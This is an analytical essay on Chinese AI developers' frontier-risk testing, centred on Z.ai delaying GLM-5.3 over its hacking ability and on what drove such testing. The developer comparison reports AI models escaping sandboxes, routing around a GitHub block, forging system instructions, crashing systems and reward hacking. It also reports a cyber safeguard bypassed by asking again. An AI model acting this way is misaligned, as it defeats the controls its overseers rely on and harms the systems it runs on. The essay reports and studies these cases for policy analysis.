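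Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which places almost no conditions on users. The GLM-5.3 licence, according to IlSoftware.it, provides for Z.ai to carry out a security review of some companies that offer the model as a service and have revenue above a set level. This gives Z.ai some influence over large hosting companies, but the licence is unlikely to deter a criminal who runs the model privately.

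The delay may have done more for the owners of vulnerable software. Working with security teams in China, Z.ai had searched real open-source projects and, after expert review, counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 of them. According to Axios, some were in the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache projects. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 might find many of the same flaws, so it made sense to warn the projects first. But only 53 of the findings were public at launch, and My Big Plunge reports that thousands were still under embargo while Z.ai notified the people affected. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so a two-week delay was probably too short for many of these.

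Z.ai was less careful with a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Around the same time, it released the model's weights under the permissive MIT licence, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions no security hold for it. The model had already been running on the model marketplace OpenRouter under the name "Ox Alpha", with no sign of who had made it. A smaller model may well be worse at hacking, but a developer should test this rather than assume it.

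### The list that disappeared

Z.ai launched a public ledger with GLM-5.3 to track the vulnerabilities and whether it had disclosed them. By October 2026 the ledger was gone from Z.ai's website, according to Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Z.ai now says on the site that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases.

Colville sees this as evidence that Chinese laboratories can disclose only what the government allows, even when they want to disclose more. Public vulnerability databases are a normal place for such findings, so the change doesn't mean Z.ai has stopped looking for flaws. But outsiders have lost the easiest way to check the company's claim of 2,436 vulnerabilities.

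The GLM-5.3 episode is still the clearest public case of a Chinese developer measuring a dangerous ability and delaying a release because of it. But Z.ai did not state a threshold, although it had promised in Seoul to do so.

### Six developers compared

The table compares Z.ai with five of its Chinese rivals. The Future of Life Institute did not grade Moonshot, MiniMax or ByteDance, but METR's list of developers with safety policies included no Chinese company.

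| Developer | Pledges signed | Safety framework | Published results on dangerous abilities or behaviour | Action taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai | Seoul (May 2024); December 2024 | None found by June 2026 | Hacking scores for GLM-5.3 | Held back weights for about two weeks |
| DeepSeek | December 2024 | None found by June 2026 | Accounts of agents getting round restrictions | Measures against reward hacking |
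| Alibaba | December 2024 | None found by June 2026 | Attempts by Qwen3.8 to leave its test environment | Reduced offensive cyber ability; withheld latest flagship's weights |
| Moonshot | Neither | None known | System crashes during the training of Kimi K3 | Reduced cyber functions in Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| MiniMax | December 2024; Seoul (joined February 2025) | None known | Reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots | None known |
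| ByteDance | December 2024 | None known | None known | New safety department |

Only Z.ai has publicly connected its action to a measured result.

Most of what the other companies have published is about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. According to Colville, DeepSeek has been the most forthcoming. It reported that one of its models, denied access to the code-sharing site GitHub, reached the site by another route, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. DeepSeek observed this behavior during training and testing, rather than in an evaluation it designed around a threat. The findings are still useful to anyone worried about loss of control, and DeepSeek published them even though they were embarrassing.

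Alibaba has gone further by testing its rivals' models as well as its own. In a paper from late September, the business group that includes its Qwen team compared Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox, a closed working environment, to look for answers. Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba did not measure how often the attempts succeeded, and it had a commercial interest in a bad result for a competitor. If the finding is right, GLM-5.3 has a tendency that Z.ai's model card does not cover, and Alibaba reported it a month after the model's weights became public.

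Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". Moonshot did not mention the model's tendency to look for answers outside its sandbox. The American start-up Frontier Security found this tendency in August, when it tested Kimi K3 in a badly configured sandbox that allowed access to some websites, and the model went straight to GitHub.

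Colville considers MiniMax the most opaque. It has written openly about reward hacking in some areas but not about whether its agents try to leave their sandboxes. MiniMax is the only other company in the table that joined the Seoul commitments.

ByteDance has disclosed the least about dangerous abilities. On 15 October 2026 Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, and Colville noted in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the company was expanding its safety testing. A department could lead to much better testing, but ByteDance had already promised in December 2024, through its cloud company, to set up a specialised safety team. It may have had a smaller team in the meantime.

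### How the Future of Life Institute graded them

For its summer 2026 index, the institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The reviewers included Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, who have both signed IDAIS statements. They graded against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic, which came first, shows how far behind the Chinese companies were:

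| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| **Overall** | **D- (0.88)** | **D- (0.87)** | **F (0.47)** | **C+ (2.66)** |

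Risk assessment is the area closest to frontier risk testing. The reviewers looked at whether a company tests for dangerous abilities before release, how hard it tries to bring them out, and whether it measures how much a model helps real people do harm. They also considered independent reviews, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. All three Chinese companies failed in this area, and the institute found no biological, chemical or cyber evaluations for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max.

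The companies did better on current harms, mainly because that grade includes benchmarks of how safely models answer, which the filing system also tests. The institute writes that all three companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety.

Pledges added very little to their scores. The institute says that companies without a framework gained marks only for signing relevant commitments. One reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments, scored 0.01 points higher than Alibaba, which had signed only the Chinese pledge. xAI and Mistral, both from outside China, also failed overall.

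The index includes only evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, so it leaves out GLM-5.3, Alibaba's sandbox tests and all the changes of that autumn. It is best read as a record of what the three companies had published before their models' hacking abilities became an international concern.

### What changed in the summer of 2026

The sceptics' strongest evidence is Z.ai's history. Z.ai reported a CyberGym score of 43.2% for GLM-5, an earlier model, but the Future of Life Institute notes that this was unrelated to a risk assessment. In Z.ai's later figures, GLM-5.2 scored 77.2% and GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%. The test settings may have changed, so the first jump could be smaller than it looks. Z.ai isn't known to have delayed GLM-5 or GLM-5.2 for safety reasons. It signed the Seoul commitments before it built any of the three models, so the signature alone can't explain why it delayed only GLM-5.3.

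Other developers also point to rising capability. According to Ding and Anderson, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber ability, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a threshold where real harm became possible. The security company CrowdStrike had already said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

Capability alone doesn't predict which companies acted. In Z.ai's tests, a recent version of DeepSeek's V4 scored 83.3% on CyberGym, nearly matching GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek isn't known to have delayed it. Moonshot cut the cyber functions of Kimi K3.1 Pro even though its predecessor, Kimi K3, had not looked especially dangerous. In July, American and British government testers jointly evaluated Kimi K3 on the 41 ExploitBench tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model never ran arbitrary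 code on a target, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3.1 Pro may be much better at this than Kimi K3, but Moonshot probably also had another reason for the cuts.

Outside attention is the obvious possible explanation. In July the newsletter AI Under Heaven reported that Britain's AI Security Institute could get round DeepSeek's cyber safeguards by asking again. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* reported that the Commerce Ministry was discussing export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu that month. If that report is right, Zhipu knew weeks before it announced GLM-5.3 that the Chinese government was considering restricting model weights.

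Washington was a concern too. The Trump administration had voiced worries about Chinese open-weight models, and the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). A company that wants foreign customers would benefit from looking careful. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with strong cyber skills would make attacks much worse, and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. His warning can't have prompted the delay, which Z.ai had announced three days earlier.

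Regulation explains the later cases better than the pledges do. According to Colville, the draft export controls of 16 October would ban the export of AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. On 29 October, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot, which had signed neither the Seoul nor the December commitments, was curbing its model's offensive cyber ability. But Moonshot may have started this work before the draft appeared, perhaps in response to the July reports.

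The draft rules could give companies a good reason to run dangerous capability evaluations, because they would need to know whether a model's success rate is too high to export. The rules could also give companies a reason to keep the results private. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3's hacking scores in August, but such scores could become evidence for a ban if the rules are adopted.

### Tests that nobody publishes

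The best reply to the sceptics is that they count publications, as SemiAnalysis did, rather than tests, and there is some evidence of private testing. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Z.ai had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final round of safety evaluations, but found no details of what those evaluations covered. Z.ai had apparently run tests it didn't publish. Moonshot and Tencent must also have had some way of measuring cyber ability to know whether their cuts had worked. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

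Chinese companies also have less reason to publish. Since 2025, national rules have required them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, according to Colville. American law has no comprehensive public disclosure requirement either, but OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks that after a major AI incident Beijing might withhold information about what happened, as it did with COVID-19, according to *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

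Draft rules could also be prompting private tests, because Chinese companies often adapt to a standard before it takes effect. The Future of Life Institute describes a draft Shanghai standard for models that handle several kinds of media. The draft lists malware, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as high-risk abilities, but requires testing only for help with cyberattacks. A company preparing for it would have much more reason to test for hacking than for the other abilities.

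Matt Sheehan's account of how companies spend their time suggests otherwise. He tells ChinaTalk that they already have to run and submit a large set of tests, and that the overwhelming majority of the work concerns political and social content. In 2023, the state made companies hold back models for three to six months, far longer than Z.ai's two weeks, while regulators worked out how to approve them. Equally large private programmes of frontier risk tests would probably have left more traces in technical papers, job titles or delayed launches. Some have begun to appear, mostly since the summer of 2026.

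Private testing wouldn't settle the question about pledges. Zhipu promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and it broke that promise no matter how much it tested. The December commitments are harder to judge because they required red-teaming before each release but did not require companies to publish the results. A company that published no results may have kept its word, but outsiders can't check.

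### What one signatory can show

Signing in Seoul did not lead Zhipu to produce a safety framework, and Moonshot restricted a model without having signed either pledge.

It is much harder to tell whether the Seoul signature made Zhipu more careful. Zhipu differed from its rivals in several ways. Its leaders had signed IDAIS statements, its staff worked with Concordia AI, and it was reportedly in talks with the Commerce Ministry. It had also trained its model to find vulnerabilities, and the model was much better at attacks than Kimi K3, which scored 32.2% on ExploitBench. Any of these could have led to the two-week delay.

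MiniMax, a second case, doesn't support the argument that the Seoul commitments made a difference. It joined them in February 2025 but has disclosed less than DeepSeek, which never joined. However, MiniMax may not have had a model good enough at hacking to require a decision like Z.ai's.

A fairer comparison would be between a signatory and a non-signatory with equally dangerous models. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek, which did not, come close to this on CyberGym. Only Z.ai is known to have held back weights for safety reasons, which slightly supports the view that signing mattered. But CyberGym measures how well a model finds flaws, and Z.ai was reacting at least partly to how well GLM-5.3 could exploit them.

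## Whether the testing would have come without each influence

Z.ai and DeepSeek differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what a pledge changed. There are few other cases to compare, since China has only about nine leading developers and a handful of institutions that run frontier risk tests. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2024 without the Seoul summit, either. Political scientists often face this problem, and one method they use is process tracing, which means searching a single case for evidence that fits one explanation better than the alternatives.

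### Hoops and smoking guns

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence by how much it can prove. A hoop test checks for something that must be true if an explanation is right. For example, a murder suspect who was abroad on the night is ruled out, while one who was in town remains a suspect but isn't proven guilty. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain any other way. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, traces the name to a murder suspect found holding a recently fired gun. Failing to find the gun weakens the case but doesn't clear the suspect.

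Here is one test of each kind for each account of China's frontier risk testing:

| Account | Hoop test | Smoking-gun test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State channels | A state body tested for a catastrophic risk. **Passed narrowly:** CAICT tested whether coding models would help with cyberattacks | A Chinese rule required dangerous capability evaluations before the first ones took place. **Not found** |
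| Diplomacy | China discussed catastrophic risks abroad before a Chinese company promised to test for them. **Passed:** Bletchley came before Seoul | Officials ordered tests so that China could join an international body. **Not found:** China created CnAISDA largely for this purpose, but CnAISDA runs no tests |
| Safety community | Testers had contact with foreign researchers before they ran their tests. **Passed** for the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI; **unknown** for Fudan | A test used material that the testers could only have got through personal contact. **Not found** for the tests of 2024 and 2025 |
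| Sceptics | Developers held models back only once the models could do real harm. **Passed:** the first known case is GLM-5.3 | A developer with no pledge, no foreign contacts and no new rule in prospect held a model back because of a test result. **Not found** |

The evidence rules out none of the accounts, and it contains no smoking gun that would confirm one. But the accounts don't exclude one another. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations can be compatible. A regulator's authority and a scientist's advice, for example, may both have been necessary for the same test, so it is more useful to ask what each influence contributed than which account is true.

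### Taking the influences away one at a time

One way to assess how much each influence mattered is to imagine China without it and ask what would be missing. The answers below are judgements, and some are much more certain than others.

| Influence removed | Name of the risk | Promise to test | Test method | Action on a result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State channels | Missing from national frameworks | December 2024 commitments lost | Mostly survives | Later cuts to cyber functions probably lost |
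| Diplomacy | Mostly survives | Seoul commitments lost | Survives | Little lost |
| Personal contact with the safety community | Mostly survives | Uncertain | Tests survive; some thresholds lost | Little lost |
| Published foreign research | Partly lost | Uncertain | Mostly lost | Uncertain |
| More capable models | Survives | Survives | Survives | Mostly lost |

Without state channels, nobody would have organised the December 2024 commitments, and Moonshot and Tencent would have had no export ban to prepare for. The test methods would hardly have changed, since Fudan and the Shanghai AI Laboratory took theirs mostly from abroad. But the laboratory is state-backed, so if state channels include research funding as well as regulation, much of China's best testing would have been lost too.

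Without diplomacy, China would have had no Seoul signatories and probably no CnAISDA. It is hard to name a test that would not have happened, except perhaps those run by Zeng Yi's Beijing institute.

The safety community is harder to remove from this history because it influences people through both meetings and papers. Without the meetings, Fudan and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could still have used the published foreign tests and software that they built on. The likely losses are Concordia AI's monitoring platform and at least some of the red and yellow lines in the framework it wrote with the laboratory. If the published research were also missing, few of the methods would remain. Chinese scientists might still have written question banks. Singer and colleagues mention one, SALAD-Bench, that covers weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. But nearly all the tests in which a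 model has to act on a real or simulated computer build on foreign work.

Published papers are a good substitute for meetings as a source of testing methods, but a weaker one as a reason to start testing. The Carnegie Endowment notes that leading Western scientists had been warning of catastrophe for many years before Chinese discussion shifted. Anyone in China could have read those warnings earlier, and some technical experts there had shared the concern since the late 2010s. Something else, perhaps ChatGPT or the dialogues, made the subject urgent. Contact may have led to earlier tests or made them respectable, even if they were possible without it.

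Capability has the opposite pattern. Most of the names and promises date from before Chinese models could do serious damage, although the expectation that they soon would may have encouraged both. Capability matters more for action, because a developer has no reason to delay a model that can't hurt anyone. The sceptics therefore have a strong case about action, but not about where the tests came from.

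### What domestic channels did with earlier technologies

China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes give some idea of what its institutions produce without the safety community's influence. In Sheehan's history of these rules, fear of an AI catastrophe plays no part.

The CAC first addressed its political concerns through a domestic body, AIIA. In early 2019 it had the alliance set up a committee on AI and online content, led by CAICT. The committee drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect users' data and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance. By 2020, about a year later, AIIA was offering an official evaluation and certificate for the news systems.

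Binding rules usually took longer. The party's main newspaper attacked the thinking behind the news app Toutiao in December 2016, and the rules on recommendation algorithms were ready five years later. The final rules on deepfakes came almost four years after the first viral face-swap video. But regulators finished their rules on generative AI only eight months after ChatGPT appeared, so they can move quickly when a technology alarms them.

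In each case they were reacting to something people could already see, such as a news app that ignored the party's priorities or an actress's face on somebody else's body. Nothing similar had happened with self-replicating AI or AI-assisted weapons when TC260 first wrote about them in February 2024. Judging by this record, domestic channels alone would probably have produced nothing until an incident, and then warnings, a pledge, a certificate and eventually a rule. The response to the OpenClaw agent in 2026 was much like this, with TC260 following the official warnings with a draft guide to using it safely, according to Concordia AI.

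On this comparison, the safety community's main contribution was to get people to look for dangers that had not yet caused a scandal. But AIIA didn't need a summit to start working on AI safety. It founded a committee on AI safety and security in September 2023, a month before the first IDAIS dialogue and before the Bletchley summit. Its head was Shi Lin of CAICT, who had also led the committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. By December the safety committee had previewed a new risk management framework. Sheehan doesn't describe the risks in that framework, so the committee may not have been working on catastrophic risks at all.

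The earlier rules also show that foreign ideas can reach Chinese regulators without organised dialogue. Almost every early article about deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. The first, in August 2018, described a project by the US military's research agency to identify fake videos. During consultations on the algorithm rules, an expert pointed the CAC to New York City's public directory of the algorithms its agencies use. China then created an algorithm registry, but the idea may not have come from New York, because the Chinese legal scholar Liu Deliang had called for such a registry in 2016.

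Sheehan has nearly conclusive evidence of what prompted the rules' protections for delivery workers. Advisers involved in the drafting told him that the protections were a response to the magazine article and the outcry that followed it. Nobody has published similar testimony about how self-replication or biological weapons got into TC260's documents.

### The same people in several channels

The removal exercise treats the influences as separate, but several important people belong to more than one of them.

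Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of CnAISDA, and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also attended the IDAIS dialogue in Shanghai in July 2025, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. If the working group writes a standard for dangerous capability evaluation, supporters of the state-channels, diplomacy and safety-community accounts will all be able to cite it as evidence.

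One of his vice-chairs is Wei Kai of CAICT, who also has a senior post at AIIA and signed the Shanghai dialogue's statement. A change in CAICT's benchmark could reflect any of these roles.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua is an earlier link between the channels. According to Singer and colleagues, he is an important outside adviser to the State Council, and he chaired the government advisory body behind the 2021 ethical norms, which demanded human control of AI. He later signed two of the first three IDAIS statements and wrote about extreme AI risks with Yoshua Bengio. His institute co-hosted CnAISDA's launch in Paris. Even the demand for human control, which looks domestic, isn't purely so, because Xue has spent much of his career dealing with foreign colleagues.

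The influences overlap, so the credit can't be divided neatly. CnAISDA probably needed both a foreign network worth joining and Chinese scientists who wanted to lead an institute, and it might never have appeared if either had been missing. Each influence could therefore be given full credit for CnAISDA, which would make the shares add up to more than 100%.

### How much similar wording should count

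Singer argues from similar wording that the Seoul commitments inspired the December 2024 commitments. How far should that similarity move someone who is undecided? Bayes' rule gives a way to work it out. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, notes that hoop and smoking-gun tests already draw informally on the same logic. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the drafters borrowed ÷ chance of the evidence if they didn't)

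The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before comparing the texts, a reader thinks there is a 40% chance AIIA's drafters worked from the Seoul text and a 60% chance they wrote their own from domestic material. The odds of borrowing are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The reader then finds the two texts closely similar, and estimates that this was 80% likely if the drafters borrowed and 20% likely if they didn't. The similarity is four times as likely if they borrowed, so the odds rise to 2.67, a probability of 73%.

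The 20% is too low if both texts could have drawn on a common source, such as the White House commitments of July 2023. Suppose there was a two-in-three chance that AIIA's drafters had worked from those. If they had, similar wording was 80% likely anyway, and if they hadn't, it was still 20% likely. The chance of similarity without borrowing from Seoul is then

(2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 60%

A common source makes the similarity much weaker evidence of borrowing. The similarity is now only 1.33 times as likely with borrowing as without it, so the odds of borrowing rise from 0.67 to 0.89, and the probability from 40% to 47%.

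AIIA's omission of the Seoul promise not to deploy a model above a risk threshold is also evidence, because the promise was distinctive. If drafters who borrowed from Seoul had a 30% chance of including it and other drafters had a 1% chance, finding it in the December text would have multiplied the odds of borrowing by 30. On those assumptions, its absence was 70% likely with borrowing and 99% likely without, which multiplies the odds by 0.71. The probability of borrowing falls to 39%, almost exactly where it started, provided that the similarity and the omission are independent pieces of evidence.

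Different numbers would give different answers, and a reader who knows that Chinese companies heard about the Seoul proposals beforehand might reasonably start well above 40%. But whatever the starting estimate, common phrases are weaker evidence than they first appear. The overlap in membership also weakens the evidence. If the same few people helped write two Chinese documents that resemble a foreign one, the second resemblance adds little, and multiplying the odds again would count the same evidence twice.

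A truly unusual phrase can prove that someone borrowed an idea, though it may not show whether they met its author. Sheehan found that the term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before Tencent's research institute used it in a May 2020 report. In January 2022 it was the title of a draft regulation. Regulators are very unlikely to have invented the same term independently, but Sheehan couldn't establish whether Tencent had lobbied for it or regulators had simply picked it up.

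### Records that could decide it

Drafting histories would be the most useful evidence. Marked-up drafts or meeting notes could show who proposed TC260's short-lived sentence on long-term risks, what they cited and who objected. A citation of the Ditchley statement would support the safety-community account, while one of the Bletchley Declaration would support the diplomacy account. If the proposal cited an OpenAI report, the drafters probably got the idea simply from reading. AIIA's working drafts could quickly settle whether its staff consulted the Seoul text as they wrote.

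A company that didn't sign in Seoul refused only if the organisers had invited it. The invited companies' replies aren't public. A reply in which a company explained that its ministry preferred a domestic text would be strong evidence that the December commitments were a response to Seoul.

Test logs would be the best evidence for settling the argument about the developers. Z.ai's logs could show when its staff first chose a hacking score that would worry them, and whether they had applied the same threshold to GLM-5.2. If they had set it soon after signing in Seoul, the sceptics would be wrong about at least one pledge. If the first entry dates from July 2026, when the Commerce Ministry was reportedly discussing export limits with the company, the threat of regulation would be a better explanation. Fudan's early project notes could show whether the team designed its replication test before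 or after it read the Beijing red lines.

Most of these records will probably stay private. Sheehan writes that the CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and doesn't always publish their names. But some scholars advertise their role as advisers, and some of them talked to him. His account came out two and a half years after the CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms. The people who wrote AIIA's commitments may be just as willing to talk, and many of them are in regular contact with foreign researchers who could ask them.
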